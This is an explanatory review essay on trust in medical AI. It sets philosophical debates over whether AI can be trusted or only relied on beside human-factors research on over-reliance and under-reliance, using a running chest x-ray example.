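# Trust in medical AI: connecting ethical arguments with studies of how people rely on it

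## What do bioethicists and human-machine researchers mean by trust?

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from data and applies them to diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Much of it serves as clinical decision support, which means that it gives clinicians a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient and they decide what to do with it. Two groups of scholars study trust in these programs. Bioethicists, who apply moral philosophy to medicine, ask whether it makes sense to trust a program and what would justify that trust. Human-machine researchers, who come mostly from psychology, engineering and computer science, run experiments and surveys to find out when people accept or reject a machine's output.

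Suppose a radiologist finds nothing abnormal on the chest x-ray of a man with a cough and a fever, but the software outlines a faint patch at the base of the left lung and displays an 85% probability of pneumonia. Anyone who thinks she may trust the software's reading needs to give a reason, such as its record on similar patients. What she will do with the reading is a factual question that can only be answered by observing radiologists at work.

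### Trust as reliance on good will

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy and set out to distinguish trusting people from merely relying on them. In one of her examples, someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They are then relying on other people's fear without trusting those people. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. The truster accepts that the other person could do harm but does not expect them to.

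The difference between trust and reliance shows when someone doesn't do what others expected. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier writes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they had counted only on his habits.

Suppose software flags a patch on an x-ray, the radiologist accepts the finding, and the patient takes antibiotics he doesn't need because the patch is only the shadow of a rib. The radiologist has reason to be annoyed with the software, as she would be with a stopped clock. But the patient has entrusted his health to the radiologist, and she can let him down. Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation in which one person trusts another with something valued and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. Philosophers dispute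 whether a program could take the radiologist's place in that relation. According to Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, an account of trust that requires good will seems to make "trustworthy AI" a category error, while one that requires only well-founded expectations can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from reliable AI.

Baier did not think trust was good in itself. She observed that exploitation and conspiracy also thrive on it, and that destroying it can be right.

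### Trust as an attitude toward machines

Accidents led engineers to a similar caution. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) describes the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

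Research on such failures is older than most medical AI. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed thirty years of it in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* and date the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987. In that study Bonnie Muir, working in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), proposed a model for adjusting how far people rely on a decision aid. Muir borrowed from theories of trust between people, and expected trust in a machine to pass through the same stages as trust in a partner: predictability, then dependability, then faith. Lee and See describe a later experiment by Muir and Neville Moray that did not fully support this theory, because faith mattered early and predictability late. Operators who had read a description of the machine's purpose began with considerable faith in it.

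In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley supplied the terms for three failures in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. Disuse is neglect of automation. False alarms commonly cause it, often because designers ignored how rare the condition is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 x-ray films show a collapsed lung, and software flags 9 of those 10 along with a tenth of the other 990. Of its 108 flags, 99 are false. A radiologist who learns to ignore the flags is behaving understandably, but she may overlook some of the nine real cases.

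Lee and See drew this work together by defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape the attitude, trust, which shapes an intention, which leads to the behaviour, reliance, if circumstances allow. So the radiologist may trust the software and still not open its output, because the queue is long and opening it takes four clicks. Or she may distrust it and follow it, because her department makes her justify every override in writing. A researcher who only counts how often she agrees with the software will misjudge her trust in both cases. People's reports can also conflict with their behaviour. Lee and See cite research in which people rejected automated aids more often than human ones,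 although their own reports suggested that they preferred the automated aids.

The other definition that researchers cite most comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who published it in 1995 for trust within organisations. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions in a model where a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, and the intention results. On that model, the radiologist could hold the same view of the software throughout, but act on its output when an error would lead to a second x-ray for the patient and refuse to when an error would lead to a biopsy.

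Lee and See say trust should rest on a system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). They come closest to Baier in discussing purpose, which includes fiduciary responsibility, a duty to put another's interests above one's own. They also count loyalty and benevolence among the most central elements of trust between people. They concede that "automation lacks intentionality", but argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. A bioethicist would then ask whose interests the designers had in mind, while Lee and See are more concerned with whether the operator knows what the designers intended.

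An experiment they report suggests that people treat the two cases differently. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Participants who thought they looked untrustworthy to others were more willing to delegate to the supposed human. Delegation to the machine showed no such pattern. One explanation is that people feel the final responsibility stays with them when they work with a machine but is shared when they work with a human partner.

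### The terms applied to the x-ray

Lee and See's practical aim was appropriate reliance. In experiments with AI advice, this usually means following the advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, though the exact measures differ. The x-ray case has four possible outcomes.

| | The radiologist follows the reading | The radiologist rejects the reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reading is correct | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
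| The reading is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance has several possible causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. If the radiologist looked at the patch, took it for a rib, and then reported pneumonia because of the 85%, automation bias would be the natural explanation. Tiredness might explain her report equally well if she clicked through at the end of a night shift.

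Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the software that make it worth trusting, whatever anyone thinks of it. Wong and colleagues point out that people can trust a poor model because its interface is persuasive, and that clinicians may not trust an accurate model if they cannot see its reasoning. Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the system can do.

Lee and See add that trust can be more or less fine-grained. It has high resolution if it rises and falls with differences in capability, and high specificity if it attaches to a particular function or moment. The radiologist might be right to trust the software on pneumonia, doubt it on rib fractures, and doubt it altogether on films from a portable machine. Displays can make these distinctions harder to draw. Wong and colleagues warn that clinicians may treat pneumonia probabilities of 51% and 95% as practically the same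 evidence when a display does not separate confidence from uncertainty.

Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. If the software reads 90 films in 100 correctly, a clinician can trust it to that degree and still accept ten wrong readings by accepting all 100. For this reason, Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare*, argued against maximising clinicians' trust. They preferred an "optimal" level that keeps some scepticism, but admitted that nobody knew what level produces the most accurate clinical decisions. Five years later, Wong and colleagues still found no consensus on how to quantify it.

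### The European guidelines of 2019

A policy document then gave ethicists and human-machine researchers a common term, "trustworthy AI". The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) the following April. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In July 2020, the group turned these requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess their own systems.

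This notion of trustworthiness is much wider than the one in human factors. In their diagram of calibration, Lee and See equate trustworthiness with the automation's capability. But X-ray software could read films very well and still fail the European requirements, for example because its maker had mishandled the patient records used in training. A radiologist's trust could then match the software's capability perfectly even though the software would not be trustworthy AI under those requirements.

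Several of the requirements also depend on how people behave. Human oversight protects the patient only if the radiologist notices the software's errors, and Parasuraman and Riley had already listed monitoring failures among the results of over-reliance. Transparency, as the group described it, includes telling people what a system can and cannot do, but studies need to test whether people then adjust how much they rely on it. In the European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the group went beyond stating principles and predicted that an ethical approach would generate user trust and wider uptake.

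In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that scrutinises automated decision-making, objected to the word "trustworthy". It argued that trusting someone involves being willing to rely on them without being able to check, or needing to, so transparency is an odd centre for a framework about trust. The objection is a good one if trust means what it does between friends. It is weaker if trust is meant in Lee and See's sense, because that kind of trust goes wrong when people lack information about what a system can do.

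### How the empirical research grew

Wong and colleagues found that only scattered papers on trust in automation appeared each year from 1987 to the mid-1990s. The clinical systems of that era followed fixed rules, such as checks for drug interactions, and clinicians learned to override their frequent, unspecific alerts. Software that learns from data raised new worries about opacity and led to many more papers. In 2024, papers on trust in AI outnumbered those on trust in automation for the first time, by 264 to 214.

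*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,156 articles from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI. Technology-focused fields produced 57.8% of them, while healthcare and medicine produced 6%. About a quarter cited Lee and See, the most-cited work. The ten most-cited sources are models of automation use, organisational trust and technology acceptance, as well as reviews, experiments and measurement scales, and none is a work of philosophy or bioethics.

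Benk and colleagues then read the 128 most-cited articles closely. In 56, the researchers applied no theoretical model of trust in AI, and only six articles contained explicit hypotheses about trust in AI grounded in a theory of trust. Researchers measured trust only once in 88 articles and wrote their own questionnaire items in 35. The most-cited article, by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, introduced LIME, a widely used method for explaining a model's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust the model but never defined "trust". Benk and colleagues wonder whether "trust" has become simply a convenient word.

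Their numbers show that the field lacks theory in general. They are weaker evidence that it neglected philosophy, because an article built on Lee and See would count as having a model even if it contained no ethics. The search also left out studies that measured reliance without calling it trust, so the numbers do not measure how well those studies use theory.

The healthcare review is an example of the separation. Wong and colleagues drew on human-computer interaction, human factors, cognitive psychology and computer science, and did not list philosophy or bioethics among their fields. They define a clinician's trust partly by expectations of the system's benevolence, a term they take from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Later they match benevolence to human oversight, safety constraints and limits on intended use. These are sensible requirements for x-ray software, but philosophers disagree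 about whether they amount to anything like good will, and the review does not address that question.

### What each side takes from the other

An ethicist may argue that the radiologist is entitled to use the software as long as she keeps the final decision. That argument depends on her judging independently after seeing the 85%, and she may not. If radiologists in her position tend to adopt the software's reading, her final say protects the patient less than the ethicist supposes.

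Experimenters also borrow from ethics. When they describe reliance as "appropriate", or as "misuse" or "over-reliance", they judge conduct against a standard that somebody has to choose. Simply counting cases of over-reliance and under-reliance gives a needless course of antibiotics the same weight as a missed pneumonia, which few patients would accept. Lee and See's definition of trust refers to the goals of the person who trusts. A radiologist's goals might include clearing the worklist by six o'clock. The patient's health counts under this definition only if the radiologist has made it her goal, and measuring her trust can't settle the moral question of how much the patient's health should count against her time.

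Lee and See wrote that accounts of trust as rational choice are useful for evaluating how much people should trust something, but may not describe how trust actually develops. A hospital that knew how much its radiologists should trust the software would still have to find out what leads them to trust it that much.

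## Can a medical AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Everyone in this debate accepts that a radiologist can rely on x-ray software. They disagree about whether she can also trust it. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that she can't, and Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, draws the same conclusion about AI in general. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Trusting someone to do something takes more than relying on them to do it.
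2. The extra element lies in the one who is trusted. It is good will, or a concern for the truster's interests, or moral responsibility for doing what the truster counts on.
3. A medical AI system has none of these.
4. So people can rely on a medical AI system but can't trust it, and it can be reliable but not trustworthy.

### The sceptics' case

Hatherley defends step 1 with two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine and come home at seven every Monday for a month, and his plan for next Monday depends on her doing it again. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and Dr Smith, his family doctor, has supported him through it for 15 years. When the pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she can relieve it somehow. Both men are relying on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

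Baier's explanation, good will, fits these cases well, since Jane can hardly have good will toward a burglar she has never met. The philosopher Karen Jones added that a truster expects the other person to be moved by the thought that the truster is counting on them. Russell Hardin held that we trust someone when we believe they take our interests into account because those interests are ours. He wrote in 2002 that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve his interests, although he might rely on it heavily.

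Other philosophers distinguish trust from reliance by what the truster thinks ought to happen. Stan only predicts that Jane will go out, while Brendan thinks that Dr Smith ought to treat him properly. Once Dr Smith knows that he is counting on her, she has an obligation to try, and he can blame her if she doesn't. Hatherley then imagines an AI system whose wrong diagnosis leads to an avoidable death. Blaming the system would be misguided, and people would instead hold its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible.

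The sceptics don't have to choose between these competing explanations, because they think software doesn't satisfy any of them. But their conclusion doesn't follow if trust can consist in something that isn't on the list in step 2.

Ryan reaches the conclusion by breaking trust into five components and checking AI against each.

| Component | Accounts that include it | Does AI qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
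| Confidence that the trusted party will do the task | All | Yes |
| Belief that it is competent to do the task | All | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what it does | All | Yes |
| The possibility of betrayal | Good will and normative accounts | No |
| The right motive, either good will or a commitment to the relationship | Good will and normative accounts | No |

Some theorists treat trust as a calculation about what someone will probably do, leaving out betrayal and motive. Ryan calls this the rational account and concedes that AI satisfies it, but objects that it describes reliance rather than trust. Ryan gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they can trust him, which seems wrong. Ryan also borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with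 the same evidence should come to similar views about how reliable somebody is, but nobody expects them all to place their trust in the same way. Parties to a peace treaty, for example, may even trust an enemy with a poor record.

Like Baier, Ryan takes betrayal as a sign of trust and disappointment as a sign of reliance. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagined a robot chauffeur that would not drive through a red light when his wife needed to get to hospital. Tavani felt let down, but conceded that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative.

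On the sceptics' view, medical AI is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues point out that an ill-willed person is untrustworthy, whereas on this view the word no more applies to software than emotions apply to tables. A radiologist who says she distrusts the software therefore makes the same mistake as a colleague who says he trusts it. The sceptics' claim concerns present systems. Ryan limits it to narrow AI, meaning programs for specific tasks, and Zanotti and colleagues treat machines with free will and full moral agency as conjecture. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers still disagree about whether to treat the systems they describe as persons.

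Ryan thinks calling AI trustworthy is a harmful mistake because it encourages people to see human qualities in AI and shifts responsibility away from its makers. Some philosophers have argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a company that sells a product is responsible for making it safe, even if the product behaves in ways the company didn't design. Ryan and Hatherley would both replace "trustworthy AI" in the European guidelines with "reliable AI". Hatherley also worries that patients will lose trusting relationships if doctors defer to software, but that prediction needs its own evidence.

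Hatherley compares trusting software to trusting the sun to rise in the east, to show how odd it is. This comparison is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody made the sun for a purpose, and nobody is responsible if it fails to rise. But a company sells x-ray software for finding pneumonia, and a radiologist who sees it miss an obvious case can reasonably say that the software should have caught it.

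### Seeking the public's trust

Ryan accepts that people can trust the organisations behind AI, and wants those organisations to deserve that trust. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) argues that governments and companies are still wrong to make public trust their aim. This argument would hold even if software were capable of good will.

Kerasidou and colleagues think that efforts to build trust in medical AI don't work. People need reasons to trust and can't do it on request, but campaigns to "build trust" tend to offer reassurance instead. Kerasidou and colleagues cite care.data, a 2013 scheme in England for reusing family doctors' records in research and for other purposes. The public worried about privacy and about commercial companies profiting from the records, and the government eventually withdrew the scheme. Policy-makers have since treated it as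 a lesson in how damaging it is to lose trust. Kerasidou and colleagues reply that officials hadn't taken people's objections seriously. Participants in a 2017 survey for the Royal Society were "highly positive" about machine learning in health, so the public wasn't simply hostile to the technology. Voluntary codes of ethics don't solve the problem either, because a company's promise to behave well reassures only those who already believe the company.

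Kerasidou and colleagues also think that aiming for trust can be dangerous. Trusting means accepting vulnerability, and a patient who trusts a technology company leaves it free to honour that trust or betray it. The law may not help the patient much. They cite legal scholars who found that gaps in English law seem to protect the companies, while clinicians may have to answer for defects in systems they chose to use.

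Kerasidou and colleagues instead propose reliance backed by enforceable rules. A company that faces penalties has a selfish reason to behave predictably, much as Baier's shoppers rely on a poisoner's fear of the guards. Trust might grow later, once the company has earned it. This kind of reliance involves more than Hatherley's because it includes open communication and clear accountability as well as predictable performance. It also shifts part of the problem to regulators, on whom patients would have to rely. Kerasidou and colleagues quote a senior health service official who found gaps in regulation and confusion about who was responsible for what. They don't explain how people could rely on a regulator without trusting it to some degree.

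### Trust as relying without checking

The replies to the sceptics begin with step 2. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, locate the difference between trust and reliance in the person who trusts. Their central concept is control, by which they mean collecting and processing further information to assess whether someone or something is reliable enough for a given goal. They distinguish three forms of trust:

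- **Simple trust** is the willingness to rely on someone or something without control.
- **Reflective trust** is the belief that they are trustworthy, in other words that they have properties that give good reason to rely on them without control.
- **Paradigmatic trust** combines the two.

A radiologist who has stopped double-checking the software's readings without thinking about why has simple trust. A colleague who has studied the software's error rates and concluded that checking is a waste of time, but still checks out of habit, has reflective trust. If the colleague stops checking, the trust becomes paradigmatic.

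Zanotti and colleagues describe how a physician comes to trust a new system. At first she merely relies on it. She notices its errors, talks to other users, and keeps revising her beliefs about its performance. She begins to trust it when she stops revising those beliefs and simply uses it. This doesn't require the software to have motives. Ferrario and colleagues can therefore accept that software lacks good will and responsibility, and deny only that trust requires them.

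Hatherley's burglar example poses a problem for this account. Suppose that after a month Stan is so sure of Jane's habits that he stops watching the house and goes to break in on Monday without checking whether she is out. He is relying on her without control, so he has simple trust in her. If he has also concluded that her habits are regular enough to make watching pointless, he seems to have reflective trust as well. Ferrario and colleagues could accept this and say that trust is broader and less noble than Baier thought. But they would still not have explained what Brendan has and Stan lacks, which was Hatherley's starting point.

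The idea of simple trust also doesn't explain betrayal or blame. If the software fails after the radiologist has stopped checking it, we can use the idea to conclude that she misjudged how much checking it needed, but not to decide whether anybody wronged her or whether the maker did anything wrong by encouraging her to stop.

A later version of the approach, in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, drops the sharp distinction between trust and reliance. It treats trust as a measure of how efficient a person's appropriate reliance is, given the resources they put into monitoring and what they expect to gain. Any reliance then involves some trust. This makes trust a matter of degree, but a sceptic would say it confirms Ryan's complaint, because it turns trust into a measure of reliance.

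### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, also treats trust as a state of the person who trusts, but tries to keep the idea that trust can be betrayed. Nguyen defines trusting something to do a task as having an attitude of not questioning that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job, and to deflect questions about whether to keep accepting it. People can have this attitude toward objects. An experienced climber trusts the rope and thinks about the climb, while a nervous beginner relies on the same rope just as much but doesn't yet trust it.

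A radiologist might adopt this attitude after spending six months testing the software. An absurd reading may still make her doubt the software on a particular film without destroying her general trust, but ordinary reasons for doubt no longer make her reconsider. Zanotti and colleagues note the resemblance to Ferrario and colleagues' account, but the difference matters in a hospital because someone with Nguyen's kind of trust resists evidence up to a point, whereas someone who has merely stopped looking for it may respond when it turns up.

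Nguyen's best example against the good will accounts is a head-on collision Nguyen had with a driver who had lost control of their car. Afterwards, Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver's good will and relied on other drivers as much as before, but could no longer drive without worrying about them. It is natural to describe this change as a loss of trust.

People who have lived through earthquakes describe feeling betrayed by the ground. Nguyen explains that when we stop questioning something, we make it part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like the failure of our own hands or memory. Ryan would call the feeling disappointment rather than betrayal. Nguyen admits that comparing how phrases sound can't settle the matter, but adds that even a metaphor needs an explanation, which mere reliance doesn't provide. That seems right, but the explanation could be shock. A person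 who has never considered that the floor might give way will react violently when it does, and this reaction doesn't show that anybody violated an obligation.

Nguyen doesn't claim that this is the only kind of trust, or that a rope deserves moral criticism. The sceptics may be right that software can't be trusted in the way Brendan trusts Dr Smith, but Nguyen thinks they are wrong to infer that we can only rely on it. Nguyen's account explains why a radiologist might be deeply upset when the software fails, but not whom she may blame. Nguyen also argues that trust in the designers can't always replace trust in the thing itself. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about the rope's history rather than the manufacturer's intentions, and makers of machine learning systems may not understand how their own products work.

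### Trust as handing over a decision

The philosopher Philip Nickel keeps the moral side of trust and asks who bears the obligation. His paper *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* contrasts simple trust with an account on which trusting an AI system means giving it discretion over medically important questions such as diagnosis or treatment. Suppose a doctor used to read a frail patient's chart and examine the patient before deciding whether to give a certain treatment. If she now goes mainly by a colour-coded risk score, she has handed part of her professional judgement to the system.

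For Nickel, the doctor trusts the software if she relies on it because she predicts that it will answer the question well and thinks that it ought to. The "ought" comes from the software's function, in the way that a thermometer ought to show the right temperature. The software can't have a moral obligation to meet that standard, but Nickel argues that the people who build and install it take on an obligation to the doctor by inviting her to rely on it.

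This answers the comparison with the sun. It also contradicts part of step 2, because the thing we trust need not be the party that bears moral responsibility. Nickel agrees with Ryan that humans are responsible for what AI does, but draws the opposite conclusion. Ryan fears that talk of trust will let the makers avoid responsibility, while Nickel uses trust to explain what they owe.

Nickel leaves open whether trust in the software is anything more than trust in its makers, but sketches how the first might be reduced to the second. One problem is that the doctor has never met the makers. Nickel replies that someone quarantined at home can trust whoever delivers the parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several. A harder problem is that good engineers can build a bad program, or the reverse, so a judgement about the program isn't simply a judgement about them. Nickel therefore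 treats both as objects of trust. The doctor hands her question to the software and trusts the makers through it, roughly as a concertgoer forms a view of a composer through the music.

A sceptic can say that this concedes the main point. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, to speak of trusting AI is to speak metaphorically of trusting those who design or use it, as with a car or a laptop. But this metaphor overlooks that in a clinic, the doctor takes her answer about a patient from the program, not from the engineers, who have never seen the patient's chart.

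Nickel's account deals well with blame and explains what could be wrong with inviting trust, since a maker can invite a doctor to hand over a decision that the software isn't fit to make. It deals less well with betrayal, because the doctor could feel betrayed by a company that misled her but not by the program. The account also contains nothing like the good will that Baier and Jones had in mind. Brendan wants Dr Smith to care whether he is in pain, and engineers who know him only as a possible user can't care about him in that way.

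### Intentions in the machine

Nickel and the others accept that software has no motives, but Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Intentional machines*. They first object that people commonly speak of trusting bridges and governments, that the sceptics consider only accounts based on motives, and that decades of research on human-computer interaction use the word "trust". The last objection is weak, since those researchers might all have been studying reliance and calling it trust. Their main argument is more interesting because they accept the sceptics' assumption that motives matter, and then look for motives in the machine.

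Starke and colleagues distinguish indirect from direct trust. A patient trusts a program indirectly by trusting the people who develop and regulate it, though they admit that this may amount only to reliance. Direct trust requires treating the program as an agent with its own intentions, which they call a "rather strong assumption". They support it with the idea that an object's meaning depends on its place in social life, and that an AI system's behavior reflects human intentions passed on by technical means. Zanotti and colleagues observe that this weakens the ordinary concept of an intention.

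Starke and colleagues propose judging medical AI on reliability, competence and intentions. They illustrate why these should be kept apart with the sentence "I don't trust Billy with that chainsaw". If Billy is four, he is incompetent and the right response is to take the chainsaw away, but if he is a furious forty-year-old lumberjack, the problem is his intentions and the right response is to run. X-ray software can also fail on any of the three. It might give different readings of the same film on different days, or be consistently poor at reading films from portable machines. Or it might read every film well but recommend follow-up scans too readily because the company that sells it also sells scans. More training data could improve its readings of portable films but wouldn't change the company's motives.

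The scans example is the best argument for including intentions, but the wish to sell scans belongs to the company. If the software's intentions are only traces of other people's, the account does not explain why the radiologist's trust should be in the software rather than in those people, or how blaming the software could make sense. Starke and colleagues have shown that a program can serve somebody's interests at the patient's expense, but not that the program itself intends to.

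Another way to deny step 3 is to base trustworthiness on a machine's obligations instead of its motives. *Honesty and Its Limits* discusses a proposal by Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and argue that an artefact has obligations because its functions come with norms. The paper questions whether a tool can have the kind of obligations that trustworthiness depends on. This doubt is reasonable, since a thermometer that reads two degrees too high is defective but has not broken a promise to anyone.

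### Is the dispute only about a word?

As a compromise, Zanotti and colleagues propose treating trust between people and trust in AI as two distinct notions with a common core. *Trust in Medical AI*, which concerns diabetes apps, describes that core as reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and attention to risk and vulnerability. If the two notions are distinct, Hatherley and Ferrario could both be right about different things, and may never have really disagreed. One way to find out is to restate their positions without the word "trust" and see whether anyone still disagrees about what to do.

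In medical education, the disagreement between Hatherley and Ferrario does look like one about words. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that a course teaching clinicians "calibrated trust" in an algorithm teaches a confusion if Hatherley is right, but makes sense on Ferrario and colleagues' account. Yet if the medical school renamed it "calibrated reliance", the lecturer could use the same slides about error rates and the same exercises on when to check.

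Suppose that x-ray software puts a green tick on films it classifies as normal, with the words "Trusted result, no review needed". The radiologists know that the software misses 4 in every 100 cases of pneumonia, and they stop opening the ticked films. Then the maker installs an update that raises this to 8 in 100. In a department that sees 500 cases of pneumonia a year, the tick will appear on 40 of them instead of 20. Should the contract have required the maker to warn the radiologists directly?

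Simple trust gives no reason to hold the maker responsible for correcting radiologists' beliefs about its software. Ferrario and colleagues do have grounds for caution about updates, because they observe that a program that learns is arguably less trustworthy than one that doesn't, unless someone controls the learning sufficiently. But they would be concerned about the software's performance and the radiologists' beliefs about it, rather than the maker's responsibility for correcting those beliefs.

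Nickel's account does give a reason. The maker told the radiologists they could leave these films to the software, so it owes them a warning when that stops being true. A rival product might have the same error rates but carry the label "Review every film". Its maker would still have duties to patients, but it would not owe the radiologists a warning on that ground, because it never invited them to hand over the decision. Ryan would hold both makers responsible for harm and would want the word "trusted" removed from the screen, however accurate the software was.

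If Nguyen is right, a warning might not be enough, because radiologists who have stopped questioning the software may treat an email about the update as one more routine notice. The hospital would do better to have someone who doesn't share their trust re-read a sample of the ticked films, or to switch the tick off until the radiologists have looked again for themselves. Only observation can settle whether radiologists really dismiss such warnings. Kerasidou and colleagues would want a regulator to enforce all of this rather than leave it to the maker's sense of obligation.

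These recommendations still differ when stated without the word "trust", so the dispute isn't only about wording. But some of them can be defended without appealing to trust. A lawyer, for example, could defend the duty to warn by saying that a company must correct a claim that customers are acting on. Nickel's account adds that the company owes this duty to the clinician as well as the patient, because the clinician gave up part of her own judgement.

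*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) treats the choice between accounts as a question of which concept would serve us best, and notes that the debate has overlooked a drawback of banning the word "trust" for AI. If only agents can be trusted, people also become less able to distrust things that aren't agents. For example, the software that recommends too many scans still reads films reliably, so a radiologist who wants to warn her colleagues can't simply call it unreliable. Hatherley could tell her to distrust the company instead, and usually that would be good advice. But the company may have closed years ago, while the hospital still runs the program with the old settings.

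## What makes trust in, or reliance on, a medical AI system justified?

A radiologist needs a good reason to act on a reading from her x-ray software, whether she trusts the software or merely relies on it. The obvious reason is that the software is usually right, but she may not know whether it is, and may be following it for some other reason, such as its clear display.

### Trust that depends on the system's quality

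Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish these cases by what causes the trust. They first require us to say what the user trusts the system to do, which they call a contract. One contract might be to detect pneumonia on adult chest films, and another to work equally well for men and women. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfill that contract. Trust is warranted if this ability causes the trust, so changing the ability could, at least in theory, change the trust.

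Their example is a well-designed screen. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good screens and good models, so a good screen often comes with a good model. But a user whose trust comes from the screen would trust the system just as much if someone made its predictions worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails her. As *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, trust can therefore be appropriate without being warranted. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* uses "warranted" more loosely. Its experts agreed that only warranted trust in medical AI should be promoted, but they meant trust that is justified, plausible and well grounded.

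The causal definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a system, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. Jacovi and colleagues take the size of the change as a sign of how much of the trust was warranted. The size of the change is an imperfect guide, though. If the software's error rate doubled, a radiologist who stopped using it would show a larger change than one who began double-checking faint patches, but double-checking might suit the new error rate better.

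Another problem is that the experiment's result depends on when we imagine the software being made worse. Suppose a radiologist trusts the software because she read a careful validation study last year. If a faulty update damaged it this morning, she would trust it just as much at noon. The experiment would therefore count her trust as unwarranted, although she has better reasons for it than most of her colleagues. Her trust would count as warranted only if we imagine making the software worse before the study, because she would then have read about a worse result.

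Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. One is the system's reasoning, which can give rise to intrinsic trust. The user has to understand how the system actually reached its output, and that reasoning has to match her own idea of good reasoning. A radiologist might gain this trust by learning that the software responds to lung density, and lose it by learning that the software responds to the lettering on the film. A patient who knows nothing about lungs couldn't gain it, however simple the software was.

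Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when people trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's endorsement, the system's results in use, or its results on test cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues regard this as trust in the evaluation itself. The test cases must resemble the patients the system will be used for, conditions must not have changed much since the test, and the score must measure what the user cares about.

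### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán has argued that evidence from outside a program can justify believing its results. Durán and Formanek (2018) first made this argument in *Grounds for trust* about computer simulations, which go through too many steps for anyone to check. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck.

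In computational reliabilism, the process is a computer program. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine with an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, the staff are justified in believing that the dose it recommends is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and expect researchers who call a method reliable to give reasons. They list four grounds, and a working radiologist could check only parts of them.

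| Ground | What it involves | What a radiologist could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and validation | Showing that the program correctly carries out its mathematical model, and that its results match observations | Whether the patients in a published validation study resemble hers, but not the code |
| Robustness analysis | Showing that differently built models give the same result | Very little, unless her hospital runs a second product on the same films |
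| A history of successes and failures | Learning from how earlier systems and techniques turned out | The local record, if her hospital keeps one |
| Expert knowledge | Having specialists approve the assumptions and recognise implausible results | Whether a reading makes sense on this film |

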